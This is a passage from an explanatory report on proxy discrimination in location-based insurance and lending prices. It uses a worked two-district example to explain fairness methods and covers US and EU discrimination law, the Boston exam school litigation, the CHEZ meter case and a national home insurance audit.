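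Hansen and colleagues also study transfers between classes of customers that leave the average premium unchanged. For example, the company could add $5 in North and take $5 off in South, turning the averaged premiums into a flat $120. Such a transfer can change the gap between racial groups only if the classes have different racial mixes. If every class were half A and half B, the company could move any amount of money between classes without changing what either group pays on average. Hansen and colleagues show that even when two classifications separate the groups equally well, one can require premiums to move much further from expected costs than the other to produce the same effect on each group.

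### What the company has to know

The company can't average race out if it doesn't know its customers' race. Prince and Schwarcz, in the *Iowa Law Review*, suggest requiring firms to collect and disclose data on protected groups, and to use models that isolate the predictive power of other variables. Many customers won't want to tell an insurer their race, and some will doubt that the insurer would use the information only to protect them.

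Without such data, analysts often infer race from people's names and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites research showing that this can distort tests for discrimination. It can also distort premiums. If the company guesses race from the district alone, the model can't separate the effect of theft from that of race, because any division of the $28 between them fits the data equally well.

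Suppose it guesses race from names instead, and is right 90% of the time for both groups in both districts. The model then attributes too little of the cost to race and too much to location. After averaging, the premiums in the two districts differ by $18.40 instead of $10, and the gap between the groups is about $11 instead of $6, so even these fairly accurate guesses remove only about half of the proxy effect.

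Random errors do less damage if the company knows how common they are. Customers could follow a procedure that makes them report the wrong group 10% of the time, so no single report reveals anyone's race for certain. If 74% of customers in South report A, the company can work out that the true share is 80%, and it can correct its cost estimates in the same way. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* applies discrimination-free pricing to data that hide individuals' protected traits.

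The method also needs members of each group in each place. If every A lived in South and every B in North, the districts would differ by $40, and no model could separate the part due to theft from the rest. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a girls' college. It has no male former students, so an insurer can't estimate what a man who went there would cost without an assumption it can't check. The insurer can ignore the college or combine it with others. The equivalent for location is to use larger zones, since exact addresses would make the problem much worse.

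A regulator may want to average out several traits at once, such as race and income. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes doing this with a barycentre, a kind of average of several pricing rules. But protecting more traits leaves fewer customers in each combination of traits and district.

Better data can bring the racial gap back. Suppose the company starts recording how far people drive to work and finds that this explains the whole $30. A long commute adds $60 to expected costs, and in both districts 75% of As and 25% of Bs have one. Once the model includes commuting distance, it gives race no weight, so averaging race out changes nothing. Group A again pays $36 more than group B, just as it would if the company charged by race. Commuting distance isn't serving as a proxy here, since long commutes do raise costs. Whether the gap is fair now depends on whether it is fair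 to charge for commuting distance.

### Race, address, theft and cost as a diagram

Some researchers try to answer such questions by drawing a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. A simple one for the two-district population has two paths:

- race → address → theft → cost
- race → unrecorded causes → cost

The first arrow represents segregation's effect on where people live. If the company sets prices by district and doesn't use race, the prices reflect both paths, because a person's address affects theft directly and is also evidence of their race, which is linked to the unrecorded causes.

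Lindholm and colleagues show that their formula removes the second path if a diagram like this is correct. Learning that someone lives in South makes it more likely that she belongs to group A, but moving a randomly chosen person to South doesn't change her race. She still has a 50% chance of belonging to group A, so her expected cost after the move is $100 + $10 + $15 = $125, which is the premium the company gets by averaging race out. Researchers write such a move as do(address = South) to distinguish it from observing the address. Lindholm and colleagues stress that their formula can be used without accepting any causal claims. They doubt that an insurer could draw a reliable diagram, because a motor insurance model often has more than 50 features.

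Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, relies much more on the diagram. It requires that a customer's premium be the same as it would have been if she had belonged to another group and everything that follows from group membership had changed too. In one of their examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars violates counterfactual fairness, because some members of that race would have driven a car of another colour if they had been of another race.

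The averaged premiums fail this test too. Of every 100 As, 80 live in South, but only 20 would if As lived where Bs do. So at least 60 of them, and possibly all 100, would have lived in a different district if they had been Bs, and paid a premium $10 higher or lower. The exact number is unknown because the data don't show which people would have moved. A flat premium passes, as long as the company has no other features that depend on race.

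Some researchers object that a difference in premiums may be fair if race affects it only through a legitimate factor. Path-specific counterfactual fairness allows for this by testing only the causal paths from race to the premium that somebody has judged unfair. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* cites work from 2024 that applied it to insurance.

### Proxies and legitimate explanations

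In 2017, Niki Kilbertus, Moritz Hardt and colleagues made a related distinction between "resolving variables" and proxies. Race influences both, but we accept its influence on a resolving variable as non-discriminatory, while a proxy shouldn't affect the decision. A regulator might call the risk of theft a resolving variable and the address a proxy.

This suggests a test with two hypothetical drivers who live in different districts but keep their cars in equally secure garages, so that theft costs nothing extra in either place. If the address is only a proxy, their premiums should be the same. A company that charges by district without race charges the southern driver $28 more, and one that averages race out still charges her $10 more, because it uses the district to estimate theft. To pass the test, a company has to measure the risk directly, for example by asking where customers park. It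 still needs to include race when fitting the model, because secure garages might be more common among Bs, and a model without race would then give a bigger discount for a garage than the reduction in theft justifies.

Somebody has to decide which variables are resolving, because the diagram doesn't show this. The four readings of an address lead to different answers, and so do different views about commuting distance. Sometimes no such decision is necessary. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) gives an example in which a driver's religion and driving record are correlated, but neither affects the other. Religion then has no effect to justify, although any premium that depends on the record will still fail statistical parity.

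The risk of theft may also result from past discrimination. Suppose the city put street lights in North but not in South because group A lived there, and the missing lights cause half of the thefts. The diagram then needs another path, from race to theft through the city's decision. Averaging race out doesn't remove this path, and Lindholm and colleagues say their method doesn't try to correct historical or current injustices. The company could spread the $5 that comes from the missing lights over all its customers. It would then charge $117.50 in North and $122.50 in South, and the gap between the groups would fall from $6 to $3.

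But it seems odd to make car owners in North pay for the city's mistake. The city could install the lights and give people in South a rebate until it has. Saxena and colleagues agree that changing an algorithm can't replace this kind of reform, but they think it can stop automated decisions from making the damage worse in the meantime. A regulator who relies on reform should therefore ask how long people in South will have to wait.

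A deeper objection is that race may not be a cause that can vary on its own. The economist James Heckman defined discrimination in 1998 as the effect of varying race while keeping everything else constant. Critics reply that belonging to a race partly consists of things Heckman's definition keeps constant, such as how other people treat you and where your family could buy a home. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued similarly in 2020 that many features which causal diagrams show as effects of sex are part of what makes sex a social category.

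If they are right, there may be no answer to what a particular customer would have paid as a member of group B. This is a serious problem for counterfactual fairness, which depends on that answer. Kilbertus and colleagues partly avoid the problem by asking what would happen if the proxy, location, changed, since people do move house. Averaging race out is safer still, because the company needs only the average cost of each group in each district. But the company then can't say that race causes the $30 difference, only that members of group A cost $30 more for reasons it hasn't found.

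### Protecting location together with race

Saxena and colleagues propose treating location and race as a "joint protected attribute" in fields with a history of discrimination by location, such as lending. Two applicants who are similar in all other respects would then receive similar decisions, whatever their race and wherever they live.

In the two-district population, this means everyone pays $120, the same as if the company deleted the address. But the two policies differ if the company has other information, such as which school each person attended. To protect location, the company can fit its model with race, district and school, and then average out both race and district. Everyone still pays $120, because the model gives the school no weight. If the company only deletes race and district, it charges former pupils of the southern school $22.40 more.

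Joint protection still leaves theft out of the premium, which fits poorly with Saxena and colleagues' objection to dropping proxies. Joint protection makes most sense where location has little to do with the purpose of the decision, or where the hazard comes from discrimination. For a hazard such as theft, averaging out race alone seems a better starting point, and a regulator can then decide whether people in South should pay the remaining $10.

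Where joint protection is impractical, Saxena and colleagues want decision-makers to treat where a poor family lives as something the family can't change. US law has traditionally protected traits that people didn't choose and can't alter, and courts have extended this to some traits that nobody should have to alter. Saxena and colleagues argue that poor families are in a similar position. Landlords in a better area may refuse a family's housing voucher even when it would cover the rent.

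One consequence is that a system that advises people it rejects shouldn't tell a poor family to move, just as it shouldn't tell an applicant with a doctorate to give it up because her salary is low for someone with that degree. A regulator could also apply the idea to premiums. Suppose half of each group in each district is poor. The company could charge poor households $120 wherever they live, and everyone else $115 in North and $125 in South. The gap between groups A and B would fall from $6 to $3. But a household in South that earned slightly too much to qualify would pay $5 more than a neighbour who just qualified, so the regulator would need to phase out the discount as income rises. The company would also have to ask customers about their income.

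### Which people each option treats alike

Each way of setting premiums implies a view about which people are similar. In the first four rows of the table, the company knows only each customer's race and district. In the last row, it also knows which school each customer attended and uses that information to set premiums.

| Pair of customers | Difference in expected cost | Use district, omit race | Delete race and district | Average out race | Average out race and district |
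|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An A and a B, both in South | A costs $30 more | Alike | Alike | Alike | Alike |
| Two As, one in each district | The one in South costs $10 more | The one in South pays $28 more | Alike | The one in South pays $10 more | Alike |
| An A in South and a B in North | A costs $40 more | A pays $28 more | Alike | A pays $10 more | Alike |
| An A in North and a B in South | A costs $20 more | B pays $28 more | Alike | B pays $10 more | Alike |
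| Two people of the same group and district who attended different schools | None | Alike | The one from the southern school pays $22.40 more | Alike | Alike |

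## What the law lets the comparison take into account

Insurers and lenders can't choose freely among these views of who is alike, because the law rules some of them out. The US Supreme Court wrote in 1985 that equal protection is essentially a direction to treat similarly situated people alike. Individual fairness is very close to this principle, and neither defines which people are similar. Nguyen and colleagues traced individual fairness to court rulings on equal protection and due process, but reported that no federal or state statute or regulation had implemented it. No American law supplies a similarity metric or ties the difference in two people's treatment to the distance between them on such a metric.

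Insurance codes probably come closest to defining similarity in law. States commonly forbid "unfairly discriminatory" rates, which usually means that differences in price must reflect differences in expected costs. But this rule doesn't settle whether an insurer may estimate those costs from an address.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without a good enough justification. Saxena and colleagues describe disparate treatment as direct or intentional discrimination and disparate impact as indirect or unintentional discrimination.

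A ban on disparate treatment keeps race out of the metric but leaves address in, unless the decision-maker chose the address as a stand-in for race. A lender that counts falling house prices against North complies, even if it turns away mostly members of group B. (An insurer that fits its model with race in order to average race out is in a more awkward position, because it does use the trait.)

A ban on disparate impact goes further. Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants in South and 20% in North, and therefore 60% of group A and 30% of group B. A legal challenge has three steps:

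1. The rejected applicants show that the lender's use of the district causes the gap.
2. The lender shows that it has a legitimate need, such as protecting itself against falling prices.
3. The applicants can still win if they show that another practice would meet that need with less harm.

The size of the location weight matters at the third step. For borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying, the extra expected loss in North was only 4% of the loan. If the lender approved 47% in South and 43% in North, it would make the same number of loans, and the gap between the groups would fall from 30 percentage points to 2.4. Disparate impact therefore works roughly like a cap on the location weight, set by the hazard the lender can demonstrate. Without disparate impact, federal law limits the lender's reasons for using an address but not how much the address counts.

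### What federal agencies have changed

Disparate impact entered American law in 1971 with *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whose diploma and test requirements excluded Black workers and had no proven connection to the job. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible".

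From 1977, the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act included an "effects test", under which a neutral credit practice could be unlawful because of its results. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that test in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July 2026. The bureau argues that the act contains no language about effects and that the test relied only on committee reports from Congress.

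The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, disputes this in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. The act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits, and the group argues that the Supreme Court relied on similar wording in *Griggs*. A 1976 Senate committee report also said that courts could consider the effects of a creditor's practices. The report is good evidence of what the committee wanted, but the current Supreme Court gives much more weight to a statute's text.

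A court may decide the question next year. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued the bureau in May 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so lenders must follow the new rule for now. The parties will file arguments until 12 January 2027.

The new rule still covers some uses of location. A neutral criterion counts as disparate treatment if it works as a proxy and the lender designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals based on protected characteristics". A lender still breaks the law if it refuses North because group B lives there, but under the bureau's reading it can refuse North because of house prices, no matter how weak its evidence about prices is.

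The bureau also narrowed a ban on discouraging people from applying. The old rule and its official commentary covered "acts or practices", which NCLC takes to include targeted advertising and sending people of colour elsewhere to apply. The new rule covers only statements, including images, that a lender knows or should know would suggest unfavourable treatment because of a protected trait. It is now harder to challenge a lender under this act for never advertising in North.

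The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgage applicants, and in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) the Supreme Court held that this act does allow disparate-impact claims. The plaintiffs alleged that a Texas agency had approved tax credits for too much low-income housing in Black inner-city areas and too little in white suburbs. The Court warned that it could be hard to call either choice of site discriminatory, because building in the inner city may concentrate poor residents and building in the suburbs may deprive a poor area of investment.

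The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) can't overturn that decision, but it can withdraw its rules for applying it. In January HUD (2026) proposed deleting its rules on discriminatory effects and leaving the matter to the courts. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) notes that HUD did not call disparate impact claims invalid. A supplemental notice from HUD (2026) in August still described the deletion as a proposal, and added a plan to remove disparate impact from the rules for organisations that receive HUD funding.

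Those funding rules implement Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which also applies to schools and universities that take federal money. The Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination, which left federal agencies to enforce the rules against disparate impact. The Justice Department removed its disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI rules in December 2025. The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

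| Decision | Can someone challenge the use of an address because of its racial effects? |
|---|---|
| Mortgage | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act, although HUD plans to delete its rules for such claims |
| Car loan or credit card | Not under the CFPB's current rule, though a court may disagree; some state laws allow it |
| School or university admissions | Not privately under Title VI, and the Education Department has stopped treating unintended effects as discrimination |
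| Car insurance | Mainly a matter of state law |

States can set their own rules. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among those with strong credit discrimination laws, and reports that Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. In September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on civil rights protections they will continue to enforce (National Fair Housing Alliance, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, 2026). A lender may therefore need to justify its use of postcodes in one state but not in another.

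### State limits on territory in insurance

California lets car insurers use territory to set premiums but limits its weight. Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, requires insurers to base premiums mainly on the driver's safety record, the number of miles driven each year and years of driving experience, in decreasing order of importance. Territory is an optional factor, and state regulations adopted in 2006 prevent any optional factor from outweighing any of these three.

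This protects a careful driver in an expensive district, but it does not limit how large the gap between racial groups can be. In the earlier insurance example, long commutes explained all of the $30 difference in cost between groups A and B. California would require the insurer to weight mileage heavily, so most of the racial gap could remain even if the insurer ignored territory.

A 2021 Colorado law looks at outcomes instead. It covers insurers' use of external consumer data, which it defines to include locations, and of algorithms that rely on such data. Under the law, an insurer discriminates unfairly if the data correlate with a trait such as race and their use produces a disproportionately negative outcome that "exceeds the reasonable correlation" to the underlying insurance practice, including losses.

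When the invented car insurer left race out of its model, it added $28 in South, of which $10 came from theft and $18 from the district's racial mix. On a natural reading of Colorado's law, the insurer could defend the $10 but not the $18. Averaging race out produces the same division. The insurer might reply that the whole $28 matches the average cost of customers in South, and the word "reasonable" in the law leaves room for that argument.

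Colorado first applied its rules on governing and testing these models to life insurers, then extended them to car and health insurers in 2025. Under a draft testing rule from 2023, life insurers would have estimated applicants' race from their names and locations, and looked further into any statistically significant difference in approval rates of at least 5 percentage points.

New York's financial regulator told insurers in 2024 to check whether external data or AI systems disproportionately harm protected groups and, if so, to look for a less discriminatory alternative. These instructions closely follow the three steps of a disparate-impact claim. Michigan banned ZIP codes as a factor in car insurance in 2019 but still allowed insurers to use other territories, so an insurer could draw new boundaries and continue to price by location. Saxena and colleagues describe two attempts in Illinois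 to keep ZIP codes out of car insurance prices, the first of which failed.

### Boston's exam schools

Boston has three selective public "exam schools", which used to admit pupils by grades and a test. During the pandemic, the city's School Committee dropped the test for pupils entering in 2021 and adopted a temporary plan. The first 20% of places went to the pupils with the best grades in the city. The committee divided the other 80% among ZIP codes in proportion to their numbers of school-age children, and ranked pupils by grades against others in the same ZIP code. It filled these places in ten rounds, each starting with the ZIP code where families had the lowest median income.

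For most school places, a pupil competed only with others in her ZIP code. A pupil in a ZIP code with many high achievers could lose a place to someone with lower grades who lived a few streets away in another ZIP code.

A simplified version using the two-district population shows who gains. Suppose all 200 people are pupils, there are 50 places, and 30% of As and 70% of Bs have high grades. South then has 38 pupils with high grades and North has 62.

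| | Citywide lottery among pupils with high grades | 25 places for each district |
|---|---|---|
| Chance for a high-grade pupil in South | 50% | 66% |
| Chance for a high-grade pupil in North | 50% | 40% |
| Expected places for group A | 15 | 18 |
| Expected places for group B | 35 | 32 |

Group A gains three places, but its six high-grade members in North are worse off. If the metric uses only grades, the second plan breaks the Lipschitz condition, because it treats pupils with the same grades differently depending on their district. A metric could instead use a pupil's rank within her district. A high-grade pupil in South would then differ from one in North, since she has outperformed more of the pupils around her. Supporters of the plan would say that rank measures ability better when neighbourhoods give children unequal chances.

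In Boston, the white share of invitations fell from 40% to 31% and the Asian share from 21% to 18%, while the Black share rose from 14% to 23% and the Latino share from 21% to 23%. A group of parents sued, arguing that the committee had used ZIP codes as a proxy for race. They had some damaging evidence of motive, including text messages in which two committee members disparaged white residents of one neighbourhood.

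The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the city in December 2023. Since the plan did not mention race, the parents had to prove both a racial purpose and a racial effect, and the court found that they had not shown the required effect. White and Asian children were about 23% of the city's school-age population but received 49% of the invitations. The parents wanted to compare each group's share with its share under the old plan, but the court saw no reason to treat the old results as the standard. It also rejected the argument that wanting to reduce racial disparities is enough to make a neutral plan unconstitutional.

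The Supreme Court declined to hear the parents' appeal in December 2024. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented and called the First Circuit's decision a "glaring constitutional error". In an earlier case about a Virginia school, he had argued that a group can do well overall and still suffer discrimination if a policy has reduced its members' chances. Justice Neil Gorsuch shared some of these concerns but saw less need for review because Boston had already replaced the plan.

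Alito's point about the comparison is strong. If a college deliberately marked down every Asian applicant by five points, Asian applicants might still win more than their share of places, and each would have a justified complaint. But his alternative depends on the old policy being a fair starting point. If the old test partly measured access to tutoring, removing it would lower some groups' chances without wronging anyone. Both sides are arguing about the right similarity metric, but they do so using group statistics.

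The Supreme Court does not settle the law by declining to hear a case. In 2025 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, revived a challenge to Philadelphia's admissions lottery for selective high schools, which had favoured applicants from certain ZIP codes. It held that a jury could find that the lottery had both a racial purpose and a racial effect.

### Electricity meters in Dupnitsa

The Court of Justice of the European Union had to choose a comparison in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (case C-83/14), which it decided in July 2015. CHEZ supplied electricity in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. It normally put meters about 1.7 metres above the ground, but in one mainly Roma district, Gizdova mahala, it fixed them on pylons six or seven metres up. The company said it did this to prevent tampering and illegal connections.

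Anelia Nikolova ran a grocery shop there. She complained that she couldn't read her meter to check bills she thought were too high. The case went ahead on the basis that she was not Roma herself.

CHEZ treated her the same as her neighbours, so comparing her with them would have shown no difference in treatment. The court compared her with customers in other districts. It held that, for access to a meter, everyone supplied by the same distributor in an urban area is in a comparable situation, whichever district they live in. In an individual fairness metric, this amounts to giving location a weight of zero for this decision.

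The court then considered whether the reason for the difference was ethnic, which was possible even though some residents were not Roma. If CHEZ had introduced or kept the high meters because most people in the district were Roma, that was direct discrimination, roughly the European counterpart of disparate treatment. The court left the final finding to the Bulgarian judges but told them what to consider. CHEZ had reportedly said that Roma people made most of the illegal connections, and it had relied on "common knowledge" instead of producing evidence of the damage. It had also put up the high meters for everyone in the district, whether or not they had tampered with one, and left them there for years, which suggested that it regarded all the residents as potential thieves.

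Nikolova could bring a claim because EU law prohibits treatment based on ethnic origin, whether or not the victim has that origin. The law also protects a person who suffers alongside a group because of a measure aimed at that group.

Even if the Bulgarian judges found no ethnic motive, CHEZ would have to justify the disadvantage to Roma people under the rules on indirect discrimination. Preventing theft and protecting the network are legitimate aims, but the company would need to show that less harmful methods would not work. There was evidence that other electricity companies had stopped using high meters and prevented tampering in other ways. The Bulgarian judges also had to weigh the insult of living in a district marked out by high meters, and the court thought the practice looked disproportionate.

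The decision shows a weakness in checking a neighbourhood policy by counting only the protected group. A lender that refuses everyone in North harms 80 Bs and 20 As, and under the reasoning in *CHEZ*, the 20 As may have the same complaint as their B neighbours. In an audit that compares the approval rates of A and B, however, rejecting those 20 As makes the policy look more balanced because it narrows the gap between the two rates.

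### Helping and harming by address

The US Justice Department applies the idea of a proxy to policies that are meant to help. In a July 2025 memorandum, *Guidance for Recipients of Federal Funding Regarding Unlawful Discrimination* (2025), Attorney General Pam Bondi treats a neutral criterion as unlawful if an organisation adopts it "with the intent to advantage or disadvantage individuals based on protected characteristics" (quoted by the law firm Pillsbury). One of her examples is geographic targeting, meaning recruitment in areas chosen mainly for their racial or ethnic composition. She also warns against scholarships for "underserved geographic areas" if the purpose is to increase the number of recipients from a particular racial group. *Key Takeaways* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, notes that the memorandum is not binding and gives the administration's view of the law.

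The CFPB's new binding rule has the same symmetry in its wording on proxies. It also no longer lets lenders use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special purpose credit programmes, which offer loans to groups who would otherwise struggle to get them. A lender that replaces race with an address in North in order to reach group B risks a claim of disparate treatment. It has a much better defence if it chooses North because incomes there are low, even though the same people would get the loans.

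Some people think using race to help is as wrong as using it to harm, because when places or money are limited, favouring one district means refusing someone in another. In their view, a pupil refused because her ZIP code has too many white or Asian children has lost her place because of race. HUD quotes the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard, which held that equal protection "cannot mean one thing when applied to one individual and something else" for a person of another colour. The Court also warned universities not to do indirectly what they may not do directly. HUD adds that disparate-impact rules push organisations to count people by race, because they can't otherwise tell whether they are at risk of liability.

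*CHEZ* unexpectedly provides some support for this side. If a harmful policy can be based on ethnicity even though it also affects non-Roma residents, then the fact that a helpful policy also benefits white pupils in poor ZIP codes doesn't prove that it is race-neutral.

The other side replies that purpose and meaning both matter. By mounting its meters high, the company signalled that it regarded a whole district's residents as thieves, and redlining implied that Black families lowered the value of a street by living there. A pupil who misses a place because her ZIP code is rich suffers a real loss, but nobody has called her inferior. Some Supreme Court opinions also support neutral methods. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in 2007 that schools may consider the racial make-up of neighbourhoods when they choose sites or draw attendance zones, and his majority opinion in *Inclusive Communities*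 allowed housing authorities to promote diversity with race-neutral tools. European law is more explicit. The directive that the court applied in *CHEZ* lets countries adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin.

Location also differs in that it may itself be the disadvantage, for example if the school in South is worse. Making an allowance for that disadvantage uses the address as a substitute for race only if the regulator chose South because of who lives there.

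One way to tell these cases apart is to imagine that the two districts exchanged schools, incomes and house prices while everyone stayed where they were. A regulator concerned about bad schools would move the allowance to North, while one concerned about group A would leave it in South. The test also works for harmful policies. A lender worried about falling prices would start avoiding South, but one that wanted to avoid group B would not.

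By this test, the case for treating help and harm alike is strongest when an organisation chooses an area only for its racial composition, and weak when it can show a measured disadvantage that it would count in any area. Many policies are meant to address both racial composition and disadvantage. Boston gave first choice in each round to its poorest ZIP codes, but the committee had also asked for a plan that would make the schools better reflect the city's racial, socioeconomic and geographic diversity.

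## Checking a system in use: neighbourhood prices and services

After a regulator has chosen a similarity metric, someone still has to check whether lenders and insurers follow it. Companies rarely publish their pricing models, so auditors usually submit cases that differ in address, or collect prices from different neighbourhoods, and compare the results.

### How an audit works

An auditor who wants to test for individual fairness has five things to do:

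1. Decide which differences between people count, and how large a difference in treatment each one justifies.
2. Find or invent people who are similar on that basis but live in different places.
3. Submit their cases to the company, or look up how it treated them.
4. Measure the difference in treatment.
5. Compare it with the difference the metric allows, taking account of chance.

In a paired audit, the auditor invents one applicant and gives her two addresses. Nothing else changes, so any difference in treatment beyond random variation must come from the address. In a matched audit, the auditor compares real people or places that are similar, or adjusts for their differences statistically. This method covers actual customers, but the company may have known something about them that the auditor didn't.

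Many auditors don't state a similarity metric. They hold some facts constant and report whatever difference remains, so the list of facts they hold constant serves as the metric. If an auditor compares only drivers with the same record, two such drivers are at distance 0 wherever they live, and any difference in price counts against the insurer. The audit doesn't compare drivers with different records, so it sets no limit on how much their prices can differ.

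A longer list of facts therefore makes an audit easier to pass. If the list is long enough, no two people match on all of them and every company passes, as with Räz's metric that included fingerprints.

### Three verdicts on the same premiums

The car insurer in the two-district population charged $134 a year in South and $106 in North when it left race out of its model. Suppose all its customers have identical driving records. Three auditors examine these premiums, each with a different list:

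| What the auditor holds constant | Difference allowed between districts | Actual difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving record | $0 | $28 | Fails by $28 |
| Driving record and the district's average claims | $28 | $28 | Passes |
| Driving record and the local cost of theft | $10 | $28 | Fails by $18 |

All three auditors calculated correctly. The second passes the insurer because average claims are $28 higher in South. But controlling for claims by district means accepting the $18 that comes from the district's racial mix along with the $10 for theft.

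The first auditor makes the opposite mistake, and would fail the insurer even if it averaged race out and charged people in South only the extra $10 for theft. An auditor who publishes a verdict without the list leaves out the part most worth arguing about.

### Home insurance in 33,000 ZIP codes

Controls made a large difference in a recent audit of American home insurance. *Redlined* (Cornelissen, Heller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, compares premiums in 32,978 ZIP codes. It uses 216,151 test quotes bought from Quadrant Information Services, which calculates what insurers would charge from the rates they file with state regulators. Every quote is for the same imaginary customer, who has an average credit score and a 20-year-old house that would cost $350,000 to replace. More than 150 such details stay fixed and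 only the location changes, so the study is close to a paired audit of the whole country.

The researchers classified each ZIP code by its largest racial or ethnic group, which did not have to be a majority. According to the Consumer Federation of America's methods appendix, this produced 28,756 white, 1,444 Black and 1,364 Hispanic ZIP codes. The quotes came from about six large insurers in each state, and the researchers gave more weight to those with a larger share of the state's market.

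The average premium was $3,184 in white ZIP codes, $3,684 in Black ones and $4,134 in Hispanic ones. Cornelissen and colleagues then used regression, a method for estimating how much of a difference remains after accounting for other factors, and added controls in stages:

| Held constant, besides the customer, house and policy | Black ZIP codes compared with white | Hispanic ZIP codes compared with white |
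|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% higher | 30% higher |
| State | 12% higher | 9% higher |
| State and weather risk | 15% higher | 14% higher |
| State, weather risk, age and density of housing, frequency and cost of claims | 10% higher | 11% higher |

Most of the 30% gap comes from differences between states, because Hispanic neighbourhoods are more likely to be in places like Florida and Texas, where insurance is expensive for everyone. Adding weather risk made both gaps wider, so extra controls don't always help the insurer's case. With the full list of controls, insurance cost about $318 more a year in Black ZIP codes and $350 more in Hispanic ones.

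The Florida figure attracted the most attention. Premiums there were $5,014 a year, or 58%, higher in Hispanic ZIP codes than in white ones, which implies averages of roughly $13,700 and $8,600. But the state figures do not adjust for local risk, and many of Florida's Hispanic neighbourhoods are around Miami, which is badly exposed to hurricanes. The state figures also show premiums 32% lower in Black ZIP codes than in white ones in North Carolina, and 6% lower in Hispanic ZIP codes than in white ones in Texas. Cornelissen and colleagues say the missing adjustment helps to explain these negative gaps, but it could equally help to explain Florida's large positive gap.

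### The replies from Florida and the insurers

Rabb (2026), in *Hispanic Neighborhoods in Florida Pay Much Higher Premiums, Consumer Group Says*, reported that Florida's insurance regulator rejected "the premise that insurance premium differences are driven by racial discrimination". A spokesman for the Insurance Information Institute, an industry group, made a fuller case in Inside Climate News' *As Extreme Weather Worsens, Black and Hispanic Homeowners Are Paying More*, arguing that using race or any proxy for it is illegal in every US jurisdiction and that many of the communities concerned face more disasters or higher repair costs.

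The industry's legal point is a weak defence, because an insurer can produce a racial gap without including race in its models. Cornelissen told the same outlet that she wasn't accusing insurers of having "some secret race factor" in them. The point about disasters is a good answer to the 58% figure for Florida, but a weaker answer to the national gaps of 10% and 11%, which remain after controls for weather and claims.

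Those controls also have problems. The researchers measure weather risk using the Federal Emergency Management Agency's estimate of the total yearly loss in a census tract, which averages about $440,000. A tract can have a high total because it contains many expensive buildings, even if each one is fairly safe. The claims data cover only 2018 to 2022, a short record for hurricanes, and are missing for 23% of ZIP codes, so the researchers filled those in with statistical estimates. When a control measures risk badly, it usually removes too little of the gap, and the remainder can look like a penalty for race.

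The claims also come from real houses, while the quotes are all for the same hypothetical $350,000 house. If houses in a ZIP code are typically worth much less than that, the average claim there will understate the cost of repairing the hypothetical house.

The federation's own averages allow a rough check. Insurers paid 7.9 claims for every 100 policies in Black ZIP codes and 5.5 in white ones, but the average claim was smaller in Black ZIP codes, at $16,176 compared with $18,989. That comes to about $1,280 per policy in Black ZIP codes and $1,040 in white ones. Claim costs per policy were therefore about 23% higher in Black ZIP codes, although premiums were only 16% higher. In Hispanic ZIP codes, claims cost about $1,065 per policy, less than 3% more than in white ones, but premiums were 30% higher. Before any adjustment for state, insurers can therefore use claims to defend their premiums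 much better in Black ZIP codes than in Hispanic ones.

A regression can still leave a 10% gap in Black ZIP codes, partly because it compares places within the same state and estimates how closely premiums follow claims in practice, without requiring any particular relationship. If insurers everywhere raise premiums by only half of any difference in claims, the regression treats half as normal. If an insurer then charges a Black ZIP code for three-quarters of the difference, the extra quarter counts as part of the racial gap, even though residents still pay less than their claims would justify. A similarity metric would fix the permitted difference in advance, so an auditor would know whether premiums should reflect half of the difference in claims or all of it.

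Another objection, which CNHI's *Homeowners of color pay higher insurance costs* attributes to the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, is that the researchers' quotes were third-party estimates instead of data on what existing homeowners pay. The estimates are better for testing the effect of an address, because real bills also reflect differences between houses and owners, but they are much worse for finding out what each racial group pays. The headline of Sczesny (2026), *Study finds Hispanic homeowners in Florida pay 58% more for insurance*, presents a gap between places as a gap between ethnic groups. A white family in a mostly Hispanic ZIP code would receive the same quote as its neighbours, so the gap between groups is smaller than the gap between places, as it was for the invented car insurer.

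Cornelissen and colleagues think the true racial gap is probably larger than their estimate, because Black and Hispanic homeowners tend to have lower credit scores and insurers charge people with low scores about twice as much. An audit of filed rates also misses anything that happens before a customer gets a quote, so a test quote could look normal even in a neighbourhood where agents are discouraged from selling policies. In 2025 Maryland's insurance regulator found that Erie Insurance had used undisclosed incentives to discourage agents from selling in mainly Black communities, particularly in Baltimore.

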